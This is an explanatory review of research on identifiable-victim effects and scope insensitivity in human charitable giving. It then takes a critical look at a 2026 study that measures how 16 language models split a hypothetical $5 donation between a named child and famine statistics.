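# Identifiable-victim effects and scope insensitivity in language model moral valuations

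## Named victims, large numbers and how concern for them is measured

People often give more to help one person whose name and story they know than to help many people described only by numbers. Their concern also tends to grow slowly, or not at all, as the number of people in need rises. Economists and psychologists have studied these tendencies for decades, often by asking people for small donations to charity. Researchers now present the same appeals to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing.

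The best-known pair of appeals comes from an experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). Experimenters approached people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania, paid them five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, and handed them a letter about Save the Children. Some letters carried a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was desperately poor and faced severe hunger or even starvation. Others gave facts about a famine: food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi, three million Zambians facing hunger, and more than 11 million Ethiopians in need of immediate food aid. Readers could give any whole number of dollars from zero to five. Those who read nothing else beforehand gave an average of $2.83 after reading Rokia's letter and $1.17 after reading the famine letter.

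The letter describing millions of times as much need raised about two fifths as much money. Every reader learned that gifts would go toward relieving the food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, and all the money went to the same charity, so a dollar presumably bought the same food whichever letter prompted the gift.

If this is a mistake, Small and colleagues see it as one of inconsistency. They do not claim that $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little, because nobody knows the correct amount to give to a stranger. By the same standard, a subject who gives less to Rokia than to the famine is also inconsistent, if a dollar does the same good in both places.

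In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between an individual life and a statistical life. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes his example of a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Schelling expected a flood of small donations for her, but hardly any in response to a report that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and preventable deaths would rise barely perceptibly. The paper adds the example of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 from the public.

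Jenni and Loewenstein point out that identifiable and statistical victims differ in several ways. An identifiable victim is more vivid. Her death is certain unless someone acts, whereas statistical deaths are only probable. She is already in danger when the decision is made, while the people a safer road would save are not yet in danger. She is also a group of one, so rescuing her saves everyone at risk. In their two studies, the share of endangered people who could be saved mattered most. They also report that scholars disagree about whether the preference for identifiable victims is a fault. Some call it irrational, and others hold that it would be immoral to leave a known person to die.

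### The effects and how they differ

An *identified victim* is a particular person in need who is singled out by a name, a picture or a story. *Statistical victims* are people in need who appear only as numbers or as an anonymous group. The **identifiable victim effect** is the tendency to give more to, or care more about, an identified victim than statistical victims in similar need.

Four other patterns often come up in the same discussions. The **singularity effect** is the finding that identifying victims increases help for one person but increases it much less, or not at all, for a group. Small (2010) credits the psychologists Kogut and Ritov with a related observation, that one child with a name and face causes more distress than a group of children with names and faces. **Compassion fade** is a fall in concern or help as the number of victims rises. **Psychophysical numbing** is the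 tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. **Scope insensitivity** means that valuations change little or not at all when the number of people affected changes greatly.

The table gives one test for each, with invented answers that would count as the effect.

| Effect | Cases for the subject to judge | Answers that show the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim effect | One named child; a hundred anonymous children | $5; $1 |
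| Singularity effect | One child, without and then with a name; eight children, without and then with names | $1, then $2; $8 both times |
| Compassion fade | One child; eight children, with the same detail about each | $4; $2 |
| Psychophysical numbing | A programme that saves 100 lives out of 1,000 at risk; one that saves 100 out of 100,000 | 8 out of 10; 5 out of 10 |
| Scope insensitivity | A programme that saves 100 people; one that saves 10,000 | $20; $21 |

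A subject can show one of these patterns without the others. Someone who gives $5 for every named victim and one cent for every anonymous one shows an identifiable victim effect, giving more to one named child than to a hundred anonymous children. But names increase this person's gifts to groups as much as to individuals, and doubling the number of victims always doubles the gift. The invented subject in the singularity row gives $2 to a named child and $8 to eight anonymous ones, and so shows no identifiable victim effect. Someone who gives $3 to every appeal, whatever its content, shows only scope insensitivity. Someone who values a programme by the share of endangered people it saves shows psychophysical numbing, but still values saving twice as many lives twice as much when the number at risk is fixed.

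Compassion fade, in which people give less as the number of victims grows, can be mistaken for an identifiable victim effect. Suppose a subject gives $4 for one child and $2 for eight, whether or not the children are named. This subject is indifferent to names but will still give more to Rokia than to the famine, so an experimenter who has only those two letters will report an identifiable victim effect. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary the name and the number independently.

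Writers use these labels loosely, which makes the problem worse. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026), a paper on graphics about humanitarian crises, illustrates compassion fade with the finding that people donate more to one identified victim than to an identified group. Others call that the singularity effect. In *Narrative over Numbers*, a preprint that tests 16 language models, Raiyan (2026) applies "psychophysical numbing" to donations that shrink as the number of hungry children rises from one to three million. Strictly, that is compassion fade, because the appeal does not specify how many lives a donation would save. "Psychic numbing" is looser still and covers any dulled feeling about mass suffering. Slovic uses it in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, where he asks why people ignore genocide. He rejects the explanation that they are insensitive to suffering, since they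 make extraordinary efforts to rescue someone in distress.

### The scope exponent

A simple formula puts a number on sensitivity to scope:

value = a × N^b

Here N is the number of victims, a is the value the subject puts on helping a single victim, and b is the *scope exponent*. With b = 1, ten times as many victims count ten times as much. With b = 0.5 they count about 3.2 times as much. With b = 0.2 they count only about 1.6 times as much, and a million victims count about 16 times as much as one. At b = 0 the number makes no difference. Below 0 the value falls as victims are added. At b = −0.1, for example, it falls by about a fifth with every tenfold increase.

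Two answers are enough for a rough estimate:

b = log(V₂ / V₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

where V₁ and V₂ are the values that the subject gives for N₁ and N₂ victims.

In the standard illustration, a survey published in 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets over uncovered oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. Some respondents read that the ponds affected 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. Their answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. From the smallest number of birds to the largest, the number rises a hundredfold and the payment by a tenth, so b = log(1.1) / log(100), or about 0.02. Between the first two numbers, b is slightly negative. A payment proportional to the number of birds would have risen from $80 to $8,000. Instead, the amount offered per bird fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. The psychologist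 Daniel Kahneman proposed that people put a price on a mental picture, perhaps of one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that the picture is the same however many birds are affected.

Whether a low exponent is an error depends largely on what N counts. The nets would save all the birds, so anyone who thinks each bird matters equally should value the larger project far more, even if they couldn't pay $8,000 for it. In psychophysical numbing, N is the number at risk while the number saved stays fixed, so the consistent exponent is 0. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* argues that knowing about people whom nobody can help should not weaken the will to help those within reach. The famine letter falls between these two cases. Five dollars feeds the same few people whether three million or 11 million are hungry, so giving the same amount as the famine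 grows is defensible, but giving less is harder to defend.

The answer scale also affects b. A subject who gives $1 for one child and wants to give in proportion to the number of children reaches the top of a five-dollar scale at five children. The gift cannot increase after that, so b over a range of one to three million victims will be close to 0 however much the subject cares about numbers. Ratings from one to five have the same problem, but choices between a smaller and a larger group do not.

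### Putting the question to a language model

According to Raiyan, people now use language models for jobs such as advising donors, evaluating grant applications and triage (deciding who gets help first). In each of these jobs, a model could favour the case with the better story over the case with more people in it. Models also write donation appeals, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that these outperform appeals written by people.

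Testing a language model begins with a *prompt*, the text that the model receives. In the basic experiment, Raiyan tells the model that it has just earned $5.00 for completing a survey and may donate any part of it to Save the Children. The prompt then gives either Rokia's story, without the photograph, or the famine statistics. The text comes from the 2006 letters or from variants with other children and other wordings. Finally, Raiyan asks the model for a whole-dollar donation from $0 to $5, ratings of how upsetting or touching the situation is, and a short explanation, all in a fixed format. The model only writes down an amount, and no money changes hands.

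The experimenter sends the same prompt many times because a model can answer differently each time. The model builds its reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model almost always picks the most probable candidate, so repeated answers are nearly identical. At higher settings, it picks less probable candidates more often. Raiyan ran each condition three times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. A second program then parses the replies, meaning that it extracts the amounts. It searches first for a figure in the requested format, then for looser wordings, then for approximate matches. Raiyan discarded replies in which all three searches failed. Finally, the experimenter compares the average amounts for the two appeals.

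The kind of model matters. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so it may well respond to the famine letter by continuing it. An *instruction-tuned model*, the kind used in commercial chatbots, has been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. Raiyan includes Meta's Llama 3 in both forms and at two sizes, which allows a direct but imperfect comparison of models with and without the further training. The smaller base model often failed to follow the answer format, so its average is based only on the few replies that did.

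Studies of this sort usually report the gap between two conditions as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely answers scatter around their average, and pooling combines the scatter of the two conditions:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

M₁ and M₂ are the average gifts to the named child and to the statistical victims, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the gifts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. A positive d means the average gift to the named child was larger.

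If a model gives the named child $3.50 on average and the statistical victims $3.00, with a standard deviation of $1.00 in both conditions, then d = 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.5. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of the gifts to the child are larger than the average gift to the statistical victims. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

That rule comes from research on human subjects, who disagree with each other a great deal. Gifts to Rokia in the 2006 experiment had a standard deviation of $2.10 on a five-dollar scale, so a gap of fifty cents gives a d of only 0.24. A model that repeats itself almost word for word might have a standard deviation of ten cents, and the same gap then gives a d of 5. The d is larger because the model's answers vary less, though the named child's advantage is still fifty cents. If a model gives $5 every time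 to everyone, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. A d for a model is therefore hard to interpret without the dollar amounts beside it.

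## What experiments on people have found

### What sets an identified victim apart

Until 1997, the evidence for the identifiable victim effect consisted largely of stories like Jessica McClure's. Jenni and Loewenstein then reported what they believed was the first systematic test. They wrote pairs of short scenarios that differed in one respect and showed them to 127 students, shoppers and campus visitors. Eighty-six people rated how important it was to act in each scenario, one scenario at a time. The other 41 saw both scenarios of a pair together and said which mattered more, or that they mattered equally.

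One pair tested vividness. A helicopter had to rescue either "a person" hurt in a traffic accident or a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents. Most raters scored the two the same, but eight favoured the secretary and 13 favoured the anonymous victim.

Another pair varied the share of endangered people who could be saved. A road safety programme would save 25 lives a year, either 25 of the 50,000 people who died on American roads or all 25 who died at one highway interchange. The interchange programme got the higher score from 44 raters and the national programme from 13. People also preferred the interchange programme by 21 to 3 when they compared the two directly, so the preference apparently held even when they could see that the number of lives was the same.

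The other two pairs of scenarios gave little evidence that people favour identified victims. Raters cared more about ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt than about ten expected deaths from an allergy, but people who saw both scenarios together showed no clear preference. Raters also thought it slightly more important to keep a camper away from a toxic pesticide than to find and treat someone already exposed to it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people favoured victims already in danger.

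A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, was a stronger test of vividness. Participants read a realistic news story about someone trapped in a collapsed garage after an earthquake. Some versions mentioned only "a man" or "a woman", some added a job, a family and quotations from relatives, and some also added a photograph. None of these details reliably changed how much people cared or how strongly they supported closing a busy highway to protect the victim. The share saved again seemed to matter, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Jenni and Loewenstein wondered whether "percentage of reference group saved effect" might be a more accurate name for the identifiable-victim effect. They also acknowledged, as a weakness in their scenarios, that a programme that saves 25 people out of 25 may sound more effective, or more believable,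 than one that saves 25 out of 50,000.

Unlike the previous two studies, Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people for money. They doubted that the share saved could fully explain the effect. Identifying someone usually means describing her, so donors may respond to her age, sex or name rather than to the fact that she is a particular person. To separate the two, they determined who the victim was without telling donors anything about that person.

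In the laboratory version, each student received $10 in tokens and drew a card that determined whether they kept or lost them. Each keeper could then share with one loser, whom they knew only by a number. Some keepers drew the loser's number before deciding how much to share, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average (39 gifts), compared with $2.12 (37 gifts) for those who drew it afterwards, a standardized difference (d) of about 0.6.

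The field version used a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes, given to 234 people around Pittsburgh who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. The letter described four families, one of whom would get the next house, without revealing which. The two versions differed only in whether they said the charity had already chosen the family or would choose it later. Gifts averaged $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a d of about 0.26. The p-value was 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. That is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the laboratory result. If both are right, people give more help to a particular person even when they know nothing about her.

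### Rokia, the famine and a lesson about bias

Small and colleagues tested whether people would still favour Rokia once they knew about the effect. Half of the 121 participants in their first study began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. Each combination of letter and lesson had about 30 participants. Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading about the famine, a difference of roughly d = 0.9. With the lesson, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson narrowed the gap almost entirely by reducing donations to Rokia.

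Participants may have taken the statement that people react "more strongly" to specific victims as a hint that they give too much. The second study tested this with 99 people, who all received the lesson. Half of them read the reverse wording, that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, and average donations in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43.

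The third study (159 people) did not include any teaching. It compared the two letters with a combined letter that contained both Rokia's story and the famine statistics. The average donation was $2.38 with Rokia's story alone, $1.14 with the statistics alone, and $1.43 with both. Adding the statistics about millions of other hungry people to Rokia's story thus reduced donations by about 40 percent.

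In the fourth study, 165 people filled in a questionnaire before reading one of the letters. One version contained arithmetic problems, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. The other asked about feelings, such as what people felt when they heard the word "baby". People who had done the arithmetic gave Rokia an average of $1.19, and people who had described their feelings gave her $2.34. For the famine, the arithmetic group gave $1.54 and the feelings group gave $1.45.

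Small and colleagues conclude that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for an identified victim but does not create sympathy for statistical ones. Every group in the fourth study completed a questionnaire, so the study by itself cannot show whether doing sums lowered gifts to Rokia or answering questions about feelings raised them. The gifts of $2.83 and $2.38 to her in the earlier studies suggest that doing sums lowered them.

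These experiments have two problems as a test of identification. First, the letters differ in much more than a name. Rokia's included a photograph and promised that the reader's money would go to her and change her life for the better. The famine letter listed the troubles of four countries and made no such promise, so donors may have given more to Rokia because they believed the money would do more good. Second, participants in the first study rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and these ratings did not differ reliably between the letters, which weakens an explanation based on sympathy. However, the ratings predicted gifts better among people who read Rokia's letter without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39), which Small and colleagues call suggestive.

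### One child against eight

*The "Identified Victim" Effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) varied identification and the number of victims independently, which the letters about Rokia and the famine did not. Participants read about one sick child or eight who would die without an expensive new drug. Some versions gave names, ages and a picture, and others gave no identifying details. In the second of the paper's three studies, 112 students at the Hebrew University said how much they would contribute. Identification raised the average pledge for one child and, if anything, lowered it for eight.

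Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated this study in 2019 with 2,003 Americans recruited online, and kept 1,835 of them for the analysis (*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, 2024). They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis after seeing the data. About half of the participants were in conditions that matched the original. Both columns below show hypothetical gifts.

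| Victims | Kogut and Ritov (local currency, no upper limit) | Majumder and colleagues (out of $5) |
|---|---|---|
| One identified child | 53 | $2.75 |
| One unidentified child | 36 | $2.85 |
| Eight identified children | 30 | $2.72 |
| Eight unidentified children | 45 | $2.70 |

Average gifts in the American replication were almost identical. Identifying a single child changed the gift by d = −0.05 (95 percent confidence interval −0.23 to 0.13). In Israel, participants had felt far more distress about the identified child than the unidentified one (d = 0.99), but in the replication distress was close to 5 on a seven-point scale in all four conditions.

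The original numbers were noisy. No condition had more than about 30 students, and the standard deviations for the two single children were 59 and 70, larger than the averages. Majumder and colleagues list the gap between those two conditions as d = 0.62, but the averages and standard deviations listed beside it give about 0.26. Perhaps the original test used transformed amounts to reduce the influence of a few very large pledges.

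The replication has its own flaws, which Majumder and colleagues discuss at length. The original question had no upper limit, while theirs stopped at $5, and in one condition about 36 percent of people chose the maximum. The photographs were slightly distorted to hide the children's faces. The participants were American online workers, while those in the original study were Israeli students. Still, the measure could pick up differences between victims. In extra conditions, eight children introduced as American attracted $2.80 and eight introduced as Russian attracted $2.22. Since this gap showed up despite the cap and the distorted photographs, it seems unlikely that they hid an identification effect of similar size.

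### What large samples show

Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, covered 41 effects from 22 experiments. Majumder and colleagues report that the average correlation between identifying the victim and helping was 0.05, which corresponds to a d of about 0.10. The correlation was close to zero in the three studies with the most statistical power, including one with 12,802 participants, where it was 0.004.

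When small studies find large effects and large studies find none, publication bias is a plausible explanation. A small study that happens to find a large effect is more likely to be published than one that finds nothing, so the average of published results is too high. Maier, Wong and Feldman corrected for this when they reanalysed the same experiments in 2023. Their corrected correlation was 0.002, and they judged the evidence for no effect to be strong.

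They also ran a new experiment based on Rokia and the famine, with hypothetical donations. An online atlas of replications lists it as a failed replication of Small and colleagues. Identification explained none of the variation in donations, and the upper limit of the 95 percent interval was 0.3 percent, which corresponds to a d of about 0.11. The experiment therefore rules out an effect near the original 0.9, but not one as small as Lee and Feeley's average.

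The same atlas covers Kogut and Ritov's paper in an entry titled *The "identified victim" effect* by FORRT, a network that promotes open research. The atlas lists one replication of each of the two classic papers, and both replications failed. Neither entry lists a test run jointly by many laboratories, which could show whether the effect depends on the country or the type of participant.

Some other recent results agree. Majumder and colleagues summarise three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 participants from different countries, that found no overall effect of identification. But Morvinski and Gordon-Hecker's large field study of real donation appeals found that adding a photograph helped.

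Most of the failed replications used imaginary money, and real donors might behave differently. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. Their 460 participants watched a video of about five and a half minutes on hunger and displacement in Somalia, then chose how much of a real $2 bonus to give away. On average, participants gave $1.02 after a video of individual people's stories and photographs, $0.86 after one of charts and figures, and $0.75 after a mixture. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically reliable. The 16-cent gap between stories and figures is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, and the sample was smaller than the 528 people the researchers had planned for.

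Donations were low after the mixed video, as they were after the letter that combined Rokia's story with famine statistics. But the mixed video contained only half of each of the other two videos, so its viewers saw fewer stories as well as more figures than viewers of the stories alone. If fewer stories were the whole explanation, the mixed video should still have raised more than the figures alone, but it raised slightly less.

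### Changing the number of victims

*Experiments in Giving* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2010) describes a Swedish experiment in which one group of students could give to Rokia, a second to a boy called Moussa, and a third to both children. The third group gave the least. Lee-Robbins and Adar credit the same finding to Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) and interpret it as compassion fade that begins with the second victim.

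Later studies have had mixed results on whether concern falls as the number of victims rises. Majumder and colleagues list one experiment that found more compassion for eight children than for one, another in which three adults attracted more help than one, and a third in which people gave a larger proportion of their money when more children were in need. Hart, Lane and Chinn ran two studies and found no difference in either between appeals for one victim and appeals for many. *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) found a preference for the single child only when people judged the cases separately.

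Culture may matter too. *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions* (Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll, 2015) compared Bedouin and Western Israeli participants, who read about either one child or eight children who needed expensive medicine. Collectivists, who place more weight on relationships and mutual dependence, were more likely to give similar amounts to the child and the group.

Giving similar amounts to one child and to eight is itself scope insensitivity. In the 2019 replication, the average donation was $2.85 for one unidentified child and $2.70 for eight, so b is about −0.03. For identified children, b is even closer to 0. Majumder and colleagues point out that this is peculiar, since eight deaths are a larger tragedy than one and should attract more resources. The $5 limit accounts for some of the flatness, but it did not constrain the people who gave less than $5.

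In the best-known experiment on psychophysical numbing, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people in 1997 whether it is better to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. People preferred the first, as Jenni and Loewenstein's participants preferred to save everyone at the interchange. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues set out to replicate the first two of the 1997 studies. Majumder and colleagues cite that paper as a reason not to take the original finding for granted.

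### Explanations and their evidence

Vividness is the explanation most people offer first for the identifiable-victim effect. Jenni and Loewenstein report that many of their friends and colleagues proposed it, but their experiments did not support it. Participants in Small and Loewenstein's study responded to a victim identified only by a number, without any vivid details.

The weaker claim that a specific person is easier to grasp than a category may still hold. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* gives an example from medicine, where no donation is involved. Physicians deciding about one patient were more likely to recommend an extra low-cost test or an in-person visit than physicians setting a policy for patients in general. *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy* adds that attention is one component of sympathy, and a single person may be easier to attend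 to than a crowd.

The evidence for distress is more direct, but it has weakened. *How far is the suffering?* (Kogut, Ritov and colleagues, 2018) summarises the earlier work on sick children as showing that feeling worried, upset and sad explained the larger gifts, while sympathy and compassion did not. The 2019 replication found a strong link between distress and giving (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 in the original) but no link between identification and distress. Distressed people may therefore give more even if a name or photograph is not what distressed them. In the Somalia experiment, viewers of the personal stories were slightly more upset than viewers of the charts (3.4 against 3.1 on a five-point scale), and people who were more upset gave more. The researchers estimated that the extra distress accounted for about nine cents in donations.

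Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments supported the explanation that people respond to the share of a group that would be saved. This also fits the famine letter, where five dollars would help only a tiny share of those in need. But it cannot explain Kogut and Ritov's result, because their drug would save either all eight children or the only child, which is 100 percent in both cases. It also cannot explain why people gave more once they had drawn another player's number, since each player who kept their money was helping one player who had lost it either way.

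Perceived impact, the belief that one's gift will make a difference, is closely related to the share saved. Small and colleagues concede that it may have contributed to their results. They included the questionnaire about sums and feelings partly because it should not change how small a donation seems relative to the need. Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström, whom Majumder and colleagues cite, attribute the identifiable victim effect to emotional reactions, the preference for saving a larger share to perceived impact, and the preference for one's own group to perceived responsibility.

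Identification may also matter only in some circumstances. In one of the 2018 experiments by Kogut and colleagues, 215 Israeli students imagined that a sick child lived in their neighbourhood, their town or their country. Pledges for an unidentified child fell with distance, while pledges for a child with a name and picture did not. Overall, pledges averaged 90 for the identified child and 75 for the unidentified one, a difference just short of significance. If this result holds up, an experiment that uses only nearby victims could miss an effect for distant ones. The evidence is modest because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so reaches significance more easily.

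### Whether favouring a known person is a mistake

One argument for the preference is based on fairness. A girl trapped in a well bears all of the risk herself. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is the same, but each person's risk is much smaller than hers. Jenni and Loewenstein report that several philosophers think a fair society should care about how risk is distributed as well as how much of it there is. One of them, MacLean, nonetheless complains that rescues of identified people "defy economic or even risk-minimizing sense".

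The reply is that the group at risk often depends on how the risk is described. A disease that kills the susceptible tenth of a population kills as many people as one that kills a random tenth, and it is hard to see why the first should get more funding. A vaccine that will kill ten people with an undetectable sensitivity is no worse than one that will kill ten people at random. The economist Kip Viscusi adds that every statistical victim eventually becomes an identified one. If an identified life is worth more, society may have been undervaluing statistical lives.

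Jenni and Loewenstein distinguish between private and public decisions. Nobody thinks parents are irrational for going to any length to save their own child. A government that put familiar victims first would in effect distribute aid according to media coverage. An adviser who ranks appeals for a donor or grant-maker seems closer to the government than to the parent.

Favouring identifiable victims also has a practical defence. Small and colleagues suggest that overspending on Jessica McClure may be a "second best" if the alternative is that people give less overall. Their lesson about the bias cut the average gift across both letters from $2.00 to $1.31. This is a good reason for a charity to print a child's photograph, but it does not show that the child pictured has a stronger claim to help than other children.

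### Findings that can serve as a benchmark

The model experiments reuse Rokia's letter, but large human samples are a better standard for them than the original experiment, which had about thirty Pennsylvanians per condition. In that experiment, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the famine victims. Large samples have not reproduced a gap near that size, and the best current estimate for people is a d between 0 and 0.1. Much of the recent evidence comes from hypothetical gifts, which are a reasonable match for a language model that only writes down an amount. A model that gives Rokia a dollar more than the famine is therefore much closer to the original participants than to people in general.

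The singularity effect is no more reliable as a benchmark. The closest replication found no evidence of it, and the original evidence came from small groups whose pledges varied widely. Later studies in which larger groups of victims received more also cast doubt on the claim that giving falls as soon as a second victim is added.

The evidence for weak sensitivity to number is stronger. When each person judges a single case, the average gift to eight children can be almost the same as the gift to one, a result supported by hundreds of participants per condition. The answer scale flattens the response somewhat, so a model's exponent should be compared with a human one only if both were measured on the same scale. Separate groups of researchers have found evidence that people prefer to save a larger share of those at risk, and in Jenni and Loewenstein's study this preference persisted under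 direct comparison. Because its replication is disputed, it can predict the direction of a model's preference but not the size.

Adding statistics to a personal story lowered real donations in two experiments two decades apart, by 95 cents out of a possible $5 and by 27 cents out of a possible $2. Because it appeared in both experiments, this effect is a better candidate than the effects of teaching and priming, whose figures above come from single experiments with roughly 30 to 40 people per condition.

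## How models give to a named child and to a statistic

The largest direct test of the identifiable victim effect in language models is a series of ten experiments by Raiyan. The first repeated the comparison between Rokia and the famine with 16 models from nine developers and yielded 3,726 usable replies. On average, the models gave $4.06 out of $5 to a named child and $3.79 to the famine victims, a gap of 27 cents (d = 0.223).

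The models varied widely around the average. One gave the child $1.60 more than the famine victims, several gave the child less, and two always gave everyone the maximum. The averages of $4.06 and $3.79 apparently exclude some of the 3,726 replies, and the gap is smaller when all of them are included.

### The appeals and the questions

Each prompt contains a single appeal. Some prompts describe Rokia or one of four other children: Moussa, a nine-year-old boy from Niger; Amina, a six-year-old girl from Ethiopia; Ibrahim, an eight-year-old boy from Zambia; and Fatou, a five-year-old girl from Malawi. The rest give the famine figures from the 2006 letter or one of four rewordings. Because there are five children and five versions of the statistics, the result does not depend on a single name or sentence. As in the original letters, though, only Rokia's appeal promises that a gift will change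 a life, so a model could favour her for that reason.

Raiyan also planned to vary the persona and the question. A *persona* is a role that an instruction assigns to the model before the appeal. Some prompts were to have no persona, some the role of a participant in a behavioural economics study, and some the role of an adviser helping a person decide how much to give. The first-person question asks how much of its own $5 the model would donate, and the third-person question asks how much a typical person should donate. In the advisory version, a person asks the model how much of their $5 they should donate. All three questions offer the same whole-dollar answers.

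### Which replies produce the headline figure

The basic experiment produced 3,726 replies, too few for this plan. Two appeals, three personas and three questions make 18 combinations. Two of Raiyan's other experiments have four combinations each and produced 3,798 and 3,701 usable replies. Another has six and produced 5,685. At that rate, 18 combinations would have produced about 17,000 replies, and four would have produced about as many as the basic experiment did. Most of the planned variations were therefore probably never run in full.

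The averages of $4.06 and $3.79 seem to come from only about half of those 3,726 replies. Raiyan lists 130 replies for most models and fewer for the rest, so 16 models can have supplied at most 2,080. The p-value of two in a million also fits a d of 0.223 from roughly 1,900 replies. With 3,726 replies, the same d would have given a p-value thousands of times smaller.

An appendix to the paper covers all 3,726 replies and gives separate averages for each temperature. The child received 30 cents more than the famine victims at temperature 0, and 12 cents more at 0.7, where most of the replies come from. Combining the two temperatures gives averages of about $3.55 for the child and $3.38 for the famine victims, a gap of 17 cents and a d of about 0.13. If the headline averages describe half of the replies, the other half must average about $3.03 for the child and $2.97 for the famine victims,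 a gap of only six cents.

Raiyan does not explain what distinguishes the two halves, but it could plausibly be the persona. Later experiments that reuse this prompt always include the participant persona, and their gifts also average close to $3, so the headline result may come from prompts without a persona.

Three of those later experiments include the same comparison with no lesson, arithmetic or reasoning instruction added. The child's estimated advantage was 36, 17 and 16 cents, well below the $1.66 gap between Rokia and the famine in the first study of 2006.

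### From d back to dollars

The table gives the averages behind the headline for each model. The fourth column is the child's average minus the famine victims' average.

| Model (developer) | Named child | Famine victims | Difference | d | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | $4.36 | $3.18 | +$1.18 | 1.56 | Extreme |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | $4.72 | $3.12 | +$1.60 | 1.55 | Extreme |
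| Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta) | $5.00 | $4.01 | +$0.99 | 1.38 | Extreme |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $5.00 | $4.13 | +$0.87 | 1.00 | Large |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | $4.29 | $3.40 | +$0.89 | 1.00 | Large |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) | $4.32 | $3.61 | +$0.71 | 0.75 | Moderate |
| Llama 3 70B Base (Meta) | $3.11 | $2.25 | +$0.86 | 0.47 | Small |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $4.29 | $3.89 | +$0.40 | 0.40 | Small |
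| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | $5.00 | $4.90 | +$0.10 | 0.30 | Marginal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | undefined | Ceiling-flat |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | undefined | Ceiling-flat |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | $3.15 | $3.30 | −$0.15 | −0.19 | Null |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 | Inverted (marginal) |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 | Inverted |
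| Llama 3 8B Base (Meta) | $1.40 | $3.00 | −$1.60 | −0.70 | Inverted (few replies) |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 | Reverse |

The models rank differently by d than by dollars. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same d, but Kimi gives the child $1.18 more than the statistic, while GPT-OSS-120B gives the child $1.60 more. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the larger Llama base model give the child $0.87 and $0.86 more, respectively, but Gemini's d is about twice as large because its answers vary about half as much.

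Claude Opus 4.6 is a more extreme case. Its d of −0.30 would count as a small-to-medium effect in research on people, but it reflects an average difference of only five cents. The averages and the d are consistent with Claude giving $3 in every reply except three, in which it gave a child $2. GPT-5.2's d of −0.85 reflects a considerably larger difference, with the famine victims receiving 68 cents more than the child.

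Kimi's top ranking in the table is based on 35 replies. At temperature 0.7, it gave the child $5 and the famine victims $3 in all 20 usable replies. At temperature 0, with 15 replies, the child's advantage was 17 cents.

### Three groups of models

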